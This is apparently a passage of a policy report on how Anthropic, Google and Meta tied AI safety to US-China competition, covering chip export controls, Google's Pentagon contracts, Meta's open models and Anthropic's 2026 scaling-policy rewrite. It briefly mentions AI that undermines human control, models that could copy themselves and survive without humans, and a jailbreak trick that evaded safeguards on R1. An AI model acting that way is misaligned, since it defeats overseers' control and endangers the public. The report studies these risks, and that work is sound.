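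Amodei also defended SB 53 on its merits. He noted that it exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said that he would have preferred a federal standard but AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He used the China argument to defend a safety law, but it was not his reason for supporting the law. In using it, he accepted his opponents' test of a good law, which is whether it helps American leadership. A stricter law that slowed the labs might fail that test and still be worth having.

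### The paper on 2028

Anthropic makes its fullest case for chip export controls in the policy paper *2028* (2026). It published the paper on 14 May, the same month that Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, and The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* called the timing "no coincidence".

Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In the first, America has tightened its controls, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead and widening their lead. When an American lab makes a major advance, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies "breathing room" to set the rules. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries, and the Chinese military uses AI for hacking on a large scale. To bring about the first scenario, Anthropic wanted stricter controls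 and enforcement, action against distillation, and the export of American AI.

Three of the paper's figures carry most of the argument, and they have different standings.

The 12 to 24 months is Anthropic's own goal. It wrote that locking in such a lead "may be possible" and showed no calculation.

The comparison with Huawei comes from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire multiplied the performance of each company's chips by the number it was likely to make, and projected that Huawei would produce 4 per cent of Nvidia's aggregate computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. He assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025 and two million in 2026, which he called very aggressive. His median case put Huawei's share under 3 per cent in 2026, so Anthropic chose the figure more favourable to Huawei.

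Anthropic's third figure was that America would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it strengthened its restrictions. Anthropic credited this only to "one study". The figure is close to the tenfold advantage that the Institute for Progress projected for 2026 if smuggling continued and legal sales did not grow.

The paper is weakest on the second test. Anthropic said only in general terms what democracies would do with the "breathing room." It did not say how large a lead would be enough, and it counted further growth in the lead as success. In 2023 Amodei had tied "breathing room" to strict standards that might slow American companies substantially. The paper has no equivalent, though later in the year it was published, Amodei proposed using the lead to slow down.

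### Kimi K3 and the open-weights letter

In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It approached American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), and the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese labs that it accused of distillation. Dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic, responded with an open letter asking the government not to restrict open-weight models.

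Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open models to protect its business. In a post on Anthropic's website, Amodei denied ever having asked for one and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His primary fear was that an authoritarian government would build AI more powerful than America's and use it for military superiority or deep repression. This could happen whether or not the model was open, and the most dangerous model might be one that a lab trained in secret for the People's Liberation Army. His secondary fear was misuse and misalignment. Open models might be worse in this respect because nobody can withdraw them, but a ban on their use by American businesses would not stop terrorists.

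He repeated his requests for chip controls and action against distillation, and also called for mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He wrote that the tests would have to be global to be effective, so Beijing would need to agree. He thought agreement was possible on biological weapons, which threaten China as well.

In 2023, Anthropic's *Core views* centred on the prospect of AI that its makers could not control. By July 2026 Amodei ranked authoritarian AI first and put alignment in the second group, though he attached a stronger safety proposal to that group than Anthropic had made in 2023.

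### The argument in four steps

Taken together, these documents make one argument.

1. Compute decides how capable a country's AI can be.
2. Export controls limit China's compute.
3. The size of America's lead decides whether one side or two will have transformative AI, and the first outcome is much safer for democracies.
4. A close race weakens safety on both sides, because labs release models sooner and governments hesitate to regulate.

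The first three steps would give even someone indifferent to safety a reason to support chip controls. The fourth step connects the controls to the safety-first rationale, and is therefore the main basis for calling Anthropic's position an extension of that rationale.

### Does compute decide capability?

Anthropic replied to Brookings that better methods let labs do more with their compute but cannot replace it. Labs find those methods by running experiments, which also need chips, so the side with more compute should improve its algorithms faster too. This advantage should grow as AI takes over more of the research.

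The recent record fits this argument only loosely. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's V3 was close to American models that were seven to ten months older. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that the American lead was "at least several months", and in July Amodei wrote that distillation could bring China's best models to within a few months of American ones. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that DeepSeek's V4 beat GPT-5.4 on competitive coding benchmarks and narrowly trailed other leading models, although DeepSeek acknowledged that it lagged on broad world knowledge. The controls date from 2022, but there is little sign that the gap between American and Chinese models widened from January 2025 to July 2026.

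RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) offers a way to reconcile this with the importance of chips. A benchmark measures the best answer a model can give, but a country's total compute determines how many copies it can run and how many businesses it can serve. On this view, compute affects the scale of AI use more than the ranking of the top models. Scale would still matter for Amodei's country of geniuses, which he defined by its millions of copies. But this view gives much less support to the idea of a long lead in "model intelligence", which Anthropic called the most important front of the competition.

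Amodei's estimate of falling costs gives a rough idea of how long a lead a compute advantage provides. Suppose a rival has the same methods but one-eleventh of the compute, and the cost of reaching any given ability falls fourfold a year. If the rival's compute stays constant, it needs about 21 months to match what the leader can train today. If its compute also grows fourfold a year, roughly the pace McGuire reports for frontier training runs, it needs about 10 months. An elevenfold advantage therefore gives a lead of 10 to 21 months, not far below Anthropic's goal, and a threefold advantage gives 5 to 10 months, about what observers have seen.

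The calculation assumes that each lab has a similar share of its country's chips and that methods spread immediately. Keeping methods secret would lengthen the lead, while distillation would shorten it.

### Do the controls limit China's compute?

The evidence that China can't make enough good chips is strong. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output would equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, against 23 million for Nvidia. That is just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's total, or up to 6 per cent at the top of the estimate's range. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. American rules have restricted it since December 2024. Epoch AI thinks that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory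 in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output.

McGuire's "very aggressive" assumptions also turned out to be reasonable. Tom's Hardware, citing the market researcher IDC, reports that Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025, almost exactly his higher figure. But Huawei accounted for only about half of the 1.65 million chips that Chinese companies delivered that year, so comparing Huawei with Nvidia leaves out much of China's production. It also leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips.

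Besides using domestic chips, Chinese labs can buy American chips legally, smuggle them, or rent them abroad. Estimates of the overall gap in compute vary with what the analyst counts. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts every AI processor in each country. The Institute for Progress counts only compute produced in 2026, and AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* starts from the present balance of compute.

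| Source | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | AI processors in each country at the end of 2025, regardless of quality | about 3 to 1 |
| AI Frontiers | total compute at present | somewhat above 8 or 9 to 1 |
| Anthropic | access to compute if America tightens its rules | about 11 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | compute produced in 2026, with no exports or smuggling | 21 to 49 to 1 |
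| Epoch AI | Nvidia's output against Huawei's in 2026 | about 25 to 1 |

Smuggling accounts for much of the difference between the higher and lower ratios. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. In January 2025 Amodei had argued that a billion dollars' worth of chips is easy to hide but "it's hard to hide $100 billion or even $10 billion". At the price implied by Anthropic's submission to the White House, about $23,500 for an H100, the median would be worth $15.5 billion. The conversion is crude, since newer chips give more compute per dollar and the smuggling took place over several years. Even so, Amodei seems to have overestimated how hard it is to smuggle chips on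 that scale.

The manufacturing controls have also leaked. McGuire reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, illicitly produced nearly three million processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. That is enough for about 1.5 million of Huawei's best chips in 2025, which use two dies each.

Renting chips is simpler because American law covers their sale but not their remote use. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asia. Amodei and Pottinger had warned about remote access in January 2025.

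Anthropic also points to distillation, in which a lab collects a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate them. It says Chinese labs have done this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and that OpenAI, Google and an industry body have condemned the practice too. The companies making these accusations lose business to distillation, though Anthropic also quotes a former ByteDance researcher who called it a shortcut. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that critics consider distillation a standard part of AI development and think Anthropic is poorly placed to complain after paying $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

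Anthropic presents all of this as a reason to enforce the controls better. That is plausible, but it makes the argument hard to disprove, because Anthropic can credit the controls when Chinese models fall behind and blame loopholes when they keep up. CSIS similarly complains that people across the debate alternately praise and condemn the controls because nobody has defined success. Anthropic's own scenarios do suggest a test. If America closes the loopholes and Chinese labs are still only a few months behind in 2028, compute matters less than Anthropic thinks.

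### Beijing's refusal to buy

American policy changed several times while Anthropic was making its case. In April 2025 the Commerce Department stopped sales of the H20 to China, as Anthropic had asked. It reversed the decision in July, but Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the chip, and Nvidia sold none, Brookings reports. In December Trump approved sales of the H200, which by McGuire's figures has over six times the H20's processing power. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the resulting rule could let up to a million chips into China, about four times as much compute as China could make that year. Yet on 22 April 2026 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, because the Chinese government had not let companies buy them.

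These refusals cast doubt on whether China is racing for general AI. A government that believed whoever had the most chips in 2027 would dominate the century would be unlikely to turn away a million of them. McGuire thought in December that Beijing had refused the H20 as a ploy to get something better, but it also refused a better chip when one was offered. Eye on China attributes the refusals to a determination to end dependence on American technology, which suggests that the government is planning decades ahead.

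The refusal does not necessarily undermine Anthropic's case. Chinese labs could already rent or smuggle the chips they most needed, so Beijing could protect Huawei's home market without hurting them much. The Wire China quotes an Nvidia spokesperson who called China's ability to "yield and scale competitive AI systems" a fact, and Chinese officials may agree.

The evidence in Anthropic's own paper is mixed, and it does not show that the Chinese government has a programme to build AGI first. The paper says China is the only other country with well-resourced labs trying to reach the frontier, and that the state has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. But it describes Beijing's priorities as the AI+ Initiative, which spreads AI through the economy, and "embodied intelligence", chiefly robots. McGuire adds that American cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centres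 as Chinese ones, though he attributes the difference to China's shortage of chips.

ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of an "unfounded confidence" in its beliefs about China and an unwillingness to consider contrary evidence. The criticism is partly fair, because *2028* doesn't discuss the possibility that Beijing mainly wants useful AI and a secure supply of chips. It does concede that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

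Anthropic could answer that China's intentions matter little, because if Chinese labs stay a few months behind, the Communist Party will have powerful AI whether or not it planned to. Anthropic also documents how the Party already uses weaker systems for censorship and surveillance in Xinjiang. This is a good reply on repression and military use, but it does not support the more urgent claim that America must hurry because China is hurrying.

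### One power or two

Anthropic's third step also assumes that a lead can last. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that a unipolar world might be temporary, but by May 2026 Anthropic was writing of an opportunity to "lock in" a lead. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes this belief as common in Washington, and criticises the assumption that other governments will readily trade their sovereignty for access to American technology.

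Theft could also quickly undo the advantage. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that the theft of a single frontier model could significantly harm export controls, because the thief would get a model trained with compute that the US had denied them. The thief would still need chips to run the model for millions of users, so controls would retain some value. But the unipolar world depends as much on the security of a few companies' servers as on the number of chips in China.

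### Would a bigger lead make AI safer?

To show that Chinese labs take fewer precautions, Anthropic cited a count in which only three of the top 13 had published any safety evaluations. It also cited tests by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, in which a version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests that used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

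These figures support preferring American labs to Chinese ones. Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that a close race made labs careless, but the figures do not show this, because a lab can neglect safety for many other reasons, including a lack of staff or of interest from regulators.

The arguments American companies have made are better evidence. After DeepSeek narrowed the gap, OpenAI cited it when asking for relief from state safety laws, the kind of pressure on governments that Anthropic predicted. But Altman was using China as a reason to build faster as early as July 2024, before R1, when he thought America was ahead. A wider lead might not end an argument that was already popular when the lead looked comfortable.

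An advantage over China also does nothing to slow competition among American labs, which are usually each other's closest rivals. It could make a slowdown easier to accept if the government imposed one on all of them. So the safety benefit of chip controls depends on a second policy, such as mandatory testing or an agreed pace. Anthropic asked for testing in its other documents, but none of the three requests in *2028* would restrain an American company.

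### Whose interests?

Nvidia has been the most vocal opponent of Anthropic's position. During the 2025 dispute over the Biden administration's chip export rule, it accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", Fortune reported. Nvidia has a clear financial interest of its own, since China provided 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue before the controls, according to McGuire.

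Anthropic stands to gain commercially from chip controls, which handicap its Chinese competitors, and from a law against distillation, which would protect its product. McGuire notes that Nvidia can barely meet American demand, so chips that don't go to China are more likely to reach Anthropic and its suppliers.

Some of Anthropic's conduct doesn't fit a simple commercial motive. It gave up sales to Chinese-controlled firms, and in July 2026 Amodei opposed a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, the measure that would have protected Anthropic's sales most directly. He appears both to believe the argument for export controls and to benefit from it.

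Nvidia's substantive objection is that China will build competitive AI regardless, so controls mainly cost American companies sales. Anthropic answers that Beijing began heavily subsidising chipmaking years before the controls, yet Chinese chipmakers remain stuck. The production figures support Anthropic, though the performance of Chinese models is Nvidia's best evidence.

In 2026 the administration applied export controls to Anthropic itself. The White House flagged a security vulnerability, Anthropic disputed how serious it was, and the resulting restrictions forced its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios. The American Action Forum sees the episode as a sign that controls are spreading from chips to AI models.

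## Google and Meta adopt national-security language

Google and Meta make most of their money from advertising, and neither was founded to make AI safe. But Google bought DeepMind, a London lab with strong views about misuse, in 2014. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis obtained a pledge that nobody would use its AI for military or weapons purposes, according to TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. Meta took up national-security arguments in November 2024 and Google did so three months later, which suggests that the histories of OpenAI and Anthropic don't fully explain the change in language.

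### Google's list of 2018

Google wrote its AI Principles after a staff revolt. It had developed AI that analysed drone footage for the Pentagon under a programme called Project Maven. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the next month, as Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported. Google decided not to renew the contract. In June Pichai published seven objectives for AI, followed by four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

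1. technologies likely to cause overall harm, although Google might proceed if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
2. weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people;
3. surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
4. technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google called its principles "concrete standards" that would affect its business decisions. It said it would still help armed forces with cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

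That year DeepMind, Hassabis and senior Google engineer Jeff Dean also pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, according to Alex Turner, a researcher who left Google DeepMind in 2026.

### What Google removed in 2025

On 4 February 2025, two weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration, Google published new AI principles in *Responsible AI*, a post that Hassabis co-wrote. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* that Google had removed its entire list of applications it would not pursue. The post replaced the list with three broad tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google also promised to stay consistent with international law and human rights, to assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks, and to consider whether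 a customer needs custom research or only widely available technology.

Google had already promised in 2018 to weigh benefits against risks and to consider whether it was supplying a general tool or a custom one. But it had also listed uses, including weapons, that it would not pursue whatever the benefit. The new principles dropped that list, so a large enough benefit could now justify a weapon.

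The post also introduced a benefit that Google could count in favour of military work. It described a global competition for AI leadership and said that "democracies should lead in AI development". It added that companies and governments that share democratic values should together build AI that protects people, promotes growth and supports national security. Google did not mention China, or say how far ahead democracies should be or what they should do with a lead.

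On the same day, Google strengthened its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of protocols for dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models. It added recommendations on preventing theft, a procedure for limiting misuse, and an approach to AI systems that deliberately undermine human control. Google had abandoned its weapons pledge but had not, at that point, abandoned its safety work. The pledge had limited how customers could use Google's AI but never how fast Google could build it.

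Human-rights groups objected at once. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International, in *Google's shameful decision to reverse its ban on AI for weapons* (2025), called on Google to restore its commitments and on governments to pass binding rules. Human Rights Watch, in *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025), predicted a "race to the bottom". It conceded that nobody outside Google knew how closely the company had followed the old principles, but noted that employees could at least cite them when objecting to a project. A Google worker said in Truthout's *Google Drops Pledge to Not Use AI to Develop Weapons, Surveillance Technologies* (2025) that many colleagues did not want the company in the "business of war".

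Google now promises due diligence to align its work with "user goals, social responsibility" and widely accepted principles of law and human rights, but a military user's goals may themselves need checking. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless" in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025).

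In Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), Hassabis said, "Our values and our intent has not changed," and that the benefits still had to substantially outweigh the risks of harm. Google's better argument was that AI had gone from a niche research subject to a general-purpose technology. The same model can schedule aircraft repairs and suggest targets, so a list of forbidden products may no longer work. But the weapons item on the 2018 list covered only technologies whose principal purpose or implementation was to injure people. Google could have kept that item and still sold general-purpose AI to the Pentagon, at least for work that did not involve injuring people.

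### Google's answer to the White House

On 13 March 2025, the date on OpenAI's reply, Google replied to the White House request for comments. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation* (2025), Google welcomed the administration's goal of AI dominance and warned that America's lead "is not assured". It complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and too little to the harm bad regulation does.

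Many of Google's requests matched OpenAI's. Google wanted faster permits for power lines, federal law to override state rules on frontier models, and freedom to train on publicly available copyrighted material. It proposed that the Commerce Department lead voluntary evaluations of the most capable models for national-security dangers. It also wanted an international norm of "home government" testing, under which a developer would work with its own government on narrow tests and other countries would accept the results. This would save American companies time, but a foreign government would have to trust Washington's judgement of a model running on its territory.

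OpenAI had cited China in support of each of its five requests, but Google mentioned China only when discussing patents. It reported that the number of American patents granted to Chinese holders had grown by more than 30 per cent in a year, and it feared that foreign owners could use wrongly granted patents to obstruct American AI developers. It based its argument for using copyrighted material on scientific progress and the burden of long negotiations with rights-holders.

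On export controls, Google came close to contradicting Anthropic. It supported the aims of the Biden administration's rule on chip exports but said the rule put disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers, of which Google is one. Both companies, though, wanted more money for the bureau that enforces the controls. Meyer (2025) observed in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that the biggest companies all had strong views about the plan but wanted different things.

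Only the patent argument in Google's submission relied on China. The promised gains in medicine, science and economic growth did not depend on competition between countries, so national security was an additional reason for speed, not the main one. The case for speed did not depend on safety either. Google said the lead should last but did not say what it was for, and it did not promise to hold back. It also asked that developers not be held responsible for what customers do with their models.

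By June 2026 Google had become more willing to accept rules, as OpenAI had. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed an independent regulator, funded by the industry and overseen by a federal agency, modeled on the body that regulates American stockbrokers. Before releasing a substantially new frontier model, a lab would have to attest that it had followed its own published safety framework, and auditors would check its procedures every year. The auditors' reports would stay confidential, and substantive tests of the models themselves would begin once the regulator had standards for them.

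Google still wanted the regulator's board to balance safety against "speed to market in a global race". Google also called missing out on AI's benefits "the greatest risk of all", a reason for speed that does not depend on competition with undemocratic countries.

### Gemini at the Pentagon

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for all its personnel that runs on Google's Gemini model. Three months later Google supplied AI agents for unclassified work, and on 27 April 2026 it signed a contract for classified work, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026).

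That contract allows the Pentagon to use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that Google had proposed limits like those Anthropic had demanded, while the Pentagon wanted freedom for all lawful uses. The final text says the system "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to control or veto the government's lawful decisions. According to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told The Information that the wording means such uses are unwelcome but would not breach the contract. Google also agreed to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks, whereas OpenAI says it kept full control of its safeguards under a similar deal.

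Even if the statement were binding, it would cover less than the 2018 list. It concerns surveillance inside the United States, while the old list ruled out surveillance anywhere if it violated international norms.

More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, had asked Pichai to refuse. Their main objection, quoted in Financial Express' *'We call on you, Sundar'* (2026), was that harmful uses on classified networks "may occur without our knowledge". This is also a serious problem for the 2025 principles, in which Google promised to weigh the benefits and risks of specific work, because Google cannot weigh uses it cannot see. A spokesperson answered that the deal extended an existing agreement and that Google still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight.

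A petition with about 4,000 signatures helped to end Project Maven in 2018, but in 2026 Google signed a contract on the day it received the letter. Money alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since Reuters put the value of such contracts at up to $200 million each, while the biggest technology companies expected to spend roughly $600 billion on AI infrastructure that year. Good relations with the government may have mattered more.

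Several researchers left over the issue. Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, argues that a company can work with Western democracies to beat China without giving in to every Trump administration demand. He is right that the claim that "democracies should lead" doesn't settle what a democracy may do with the technology. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had worked on routing electricity through power grids, resigned in October 2026 over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli governments. She told colleagues that racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions was "a terrible idea" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

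### Hassabis on cooperation

A week after Google said that democracies should lead in AI, Hassabis argued for broader cooperation at the Paris AI Action Summit. He said that AI becomes harder to keep safe the more it becomes a race, and that rules work only if most nations agree to them, a difficulty he compared to that of climate policy (Axios, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). He has repeatedly said that cooperation becomes more essential as AI approaches superhuman ability. "It's going to require everybody to come together," he said in early 2025, a remark quoted a year later in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

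Wanting democracies to lead is consistent with wanting every major power to accept safety rules. A lead might help win agreement if the leader offered to slow down or share something in return. Google has not made that argument in its policy papers. Hassabis's "everybody" presumably includes China, but in its 2025 post Google wrote about cooperation among those who share democratic values, and under its 2026 proposal other countries would automatically accept models that the American regulator had verified.

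His most concrete proposal was also American. On 14 July 2026 he called for a "Frontier AI Standards Body" to test models before release, at first voluntarily, with binding rules possible later, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. The proposal goes further than Google's 2025 submission, but it would not bind anyone in China.

Turner, writing in Transformer, contrasts Hassabis's claim that "nothing's changed about our principles" with the post he co-wrote, which removed the bans on weapons and surveillance. That criticism is hard to answer. It applies less to Hassabis's warnings about racing, which he made at the same time as the revision and has kept making. But those warnings may be a poor guide to what Google will do. Fortune (2026) reported that a reshuffle had given Hassabis a chairman's role and that employees wondered whether he would keep any real influence over DeepMind's direction.

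### Meta's open models

Meta had much less of a safety-first rationale to give up. It publicly released the weights of its Llama models and justified this mainly by the benefits. In a March 2024 submission to the American government, Meta (2024) argued that open models make innovation affordable and could help poorer countries reach the United Nations' development goals. It also noted that American agencies were building tools on Llama to improve their services, not to compete with China.

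Llama's terms forbade military use. Shortly before Meta changed its policy, Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had used Llama to build a chatbot for intelligence analysis and planning. According to GZERO Media, Meta said this broke its rules but called the role of a single outdated American model "irrelevant" given China's own efforts.

In November 2024 Meta made Llama available to American defence and security agencies and their contractors. Clegg's *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) listed 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Scale AI was adapting Llama for planning operations and finding adversaries' weak points, and Oracle was using it to help technicians repair aircraft faster.

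Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, predicted that one open standard for AI would emerge, as Linux and Android had in software, "whether the United States engages or not". China was racing to develop its own open models, so he wanted the standard to be American. His argument is similar in structure to that of Bostrom's scientists, who said the research would happen anyway. Fortune (2024) described Clegg's post as an attempt to establish Meta's version of open-source AI as the correct one.

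The old ban had kept out American contractors who obey licences but failed to stop Chinese military researchers, so lifting it for the Pentagon is easy to defend. The larger argument is harder to defend, because the Chinese military can download any model that American agencies can. An openly released model therefore gives America no edge in capability, only whatever advantage it has in the chips and skill to run it, though Clegg hoped to help the country "retain its technological edge while spreading access". Meta could offer influence if the world's developers built on American models.

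That influence may not last, because a business can switch models far more easily than operating systems. Clegg was right that capable open models would spread, but nothing guaranteed that they would be American, as China's Kimi K3 had shown by July 2026. That month, Meta signed "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", an industry letter defending open models.

Four days after the letter, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a different case. According to Axios, he argued that giving everyone their own "personal superintelligence" would keep a few firms and states from controlling the future. This argument for spreading AI does not depend on China, and it could apply to Washington as well as Beijing.

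In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a pledge not to develop or deploy a model at all if its risks cannot be kept below set thresholds. Meta's decision in November 2024 did not withdraw that pledge. The rule it relaxed for the Pentagon, like Google's, was about how AI could be used. Clegg wrote that countries using AI for national security were responsible for deploying it ethically. His post did not mention the Seoul pledge or say that Meta would withhold a model that proved too dangerous to release. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 also said that the company would stop development at the critical risk level.

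## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy

Unlike Google's weapons pledge and Meta's licence terms, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy restricted how fast the company could build AI. In September 2023, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a dangerous model until suitable safeguards were ready. It withdrew most of that promise in February 2026.

### How the promise worked

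In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the American government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. A chess program would be at level 1. Anthropic put Claude 2 at level 2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to help an attacker much. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

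Each level had two sets of safeguards. Anthropic had to have the containment measures, mainly security against theft, in place before it trained a model of that level, and the deployment measures in place before anyone used one. If its ability to build models grew faster than its ability to meet these requirements, it would pause training or "delay the deployment of new models". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

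To get early warning of danger, Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as extra computing power. It aimed to set the warning threshold at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the threshold at one test could therefore reach at most four times the threshold by the next, or about two-thirds of the dangerous level. If a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training. If a model had already reached the dangerous level, Anthropic would lock away its weights and consider deleting them.

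These rules were precise enough for Anthropic to identify its own violations. In October 2024, it admitted in its update log (Anthropic, 2026) that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that the tests in one area were not designed to show the sixfold margin.

Version 1.0 dealt with rivals in two places. In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out relaxing a safety level on the grounds that other companies' models were just as dangerous, because this could start a "race to the bottom". Elsewhere it made a very narrow national-security exception for an extreme emergency, in which a clearly bad actor "such as a rogue state" was scaling so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially, but only after consulting governments.

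Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had four capability thresholds, two for weapons of mass destruction and two for the automation of AI research, each with its own required safeguards. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. The company still promised to pause training if security fell short. But a footnote said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection and so endangered the world, reasoning that its own models would then add little to the risk. In that case it would acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to regulate. Anthropic had therefore qualified its 2023 position at least nine months before the rewrite.

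### What changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out the plans whatever other companies do. The recommendations are stricter, and the company wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
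|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses training or withholds the model | Anthropic must delay only in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors |
| Standard of safety | Anthropic keeps the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever others do | Anthropic keeps or improves its level 3 protections; most stricter standards become recommendations for the industry |
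| More capable future models | Anthropic specifies the safeguards before training a model that needs them | Developers should make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained |
| Careless rivals | No excuse in 2023; by 2025, a possible reason to lower safeguards | They can release Anthropic from the duty to delay |
| Publication | Test results or summaries when a model comes out | A Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

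The difference is clearest in protection against theft. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress needed security good enough to stop state-level adversaries from stealing it. In version 3.0, that standard is in the column of recommendations. For such models, Anthropic itself plans to carry out "moonshot" research into better security and to monitor its staff and AI systems more closely.

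Most of the additions are about openness. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists targets for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One target is for Anthropic to find a way to attack its own safeguards more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug-bounty programme do. Anthropic described the targets as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and will grade its own progress.

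In each Risk Report, Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models and explain why the benefits justify it. It must acknowledge any significant risk a model poses, even when rival models make that model's contribution look small. If Anthropic relies heavily on that comparison to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. An outside expert must review any report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

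### The condition about a lead

Anthropic set out its remaining duties to delay in an appendix on competitors. The first applies if Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as long as necessary "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second applies if there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match their precautions before it proceeds.

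Suppose that Anthropic needs eight months to make a model safe, is five months ahead of its rival, and considers two months the smallest significant lead. Under the old policy, it would wait all eight months. Under the new one, it has to wait only three months if the rival keeps moving at the same speed, because by then its lead will have shrunk to two months. Five months of safety work would remain. If the rival is careless and has already caught up, Anthropic doesn't have to wait at all.

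Neither situation therefore covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the kind of race that safety researchers fear most. Under version 2.2, doubt about a model's abilities was a reason for caution. Anthropic now has to delay only if it has clear evidence about its competitors, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

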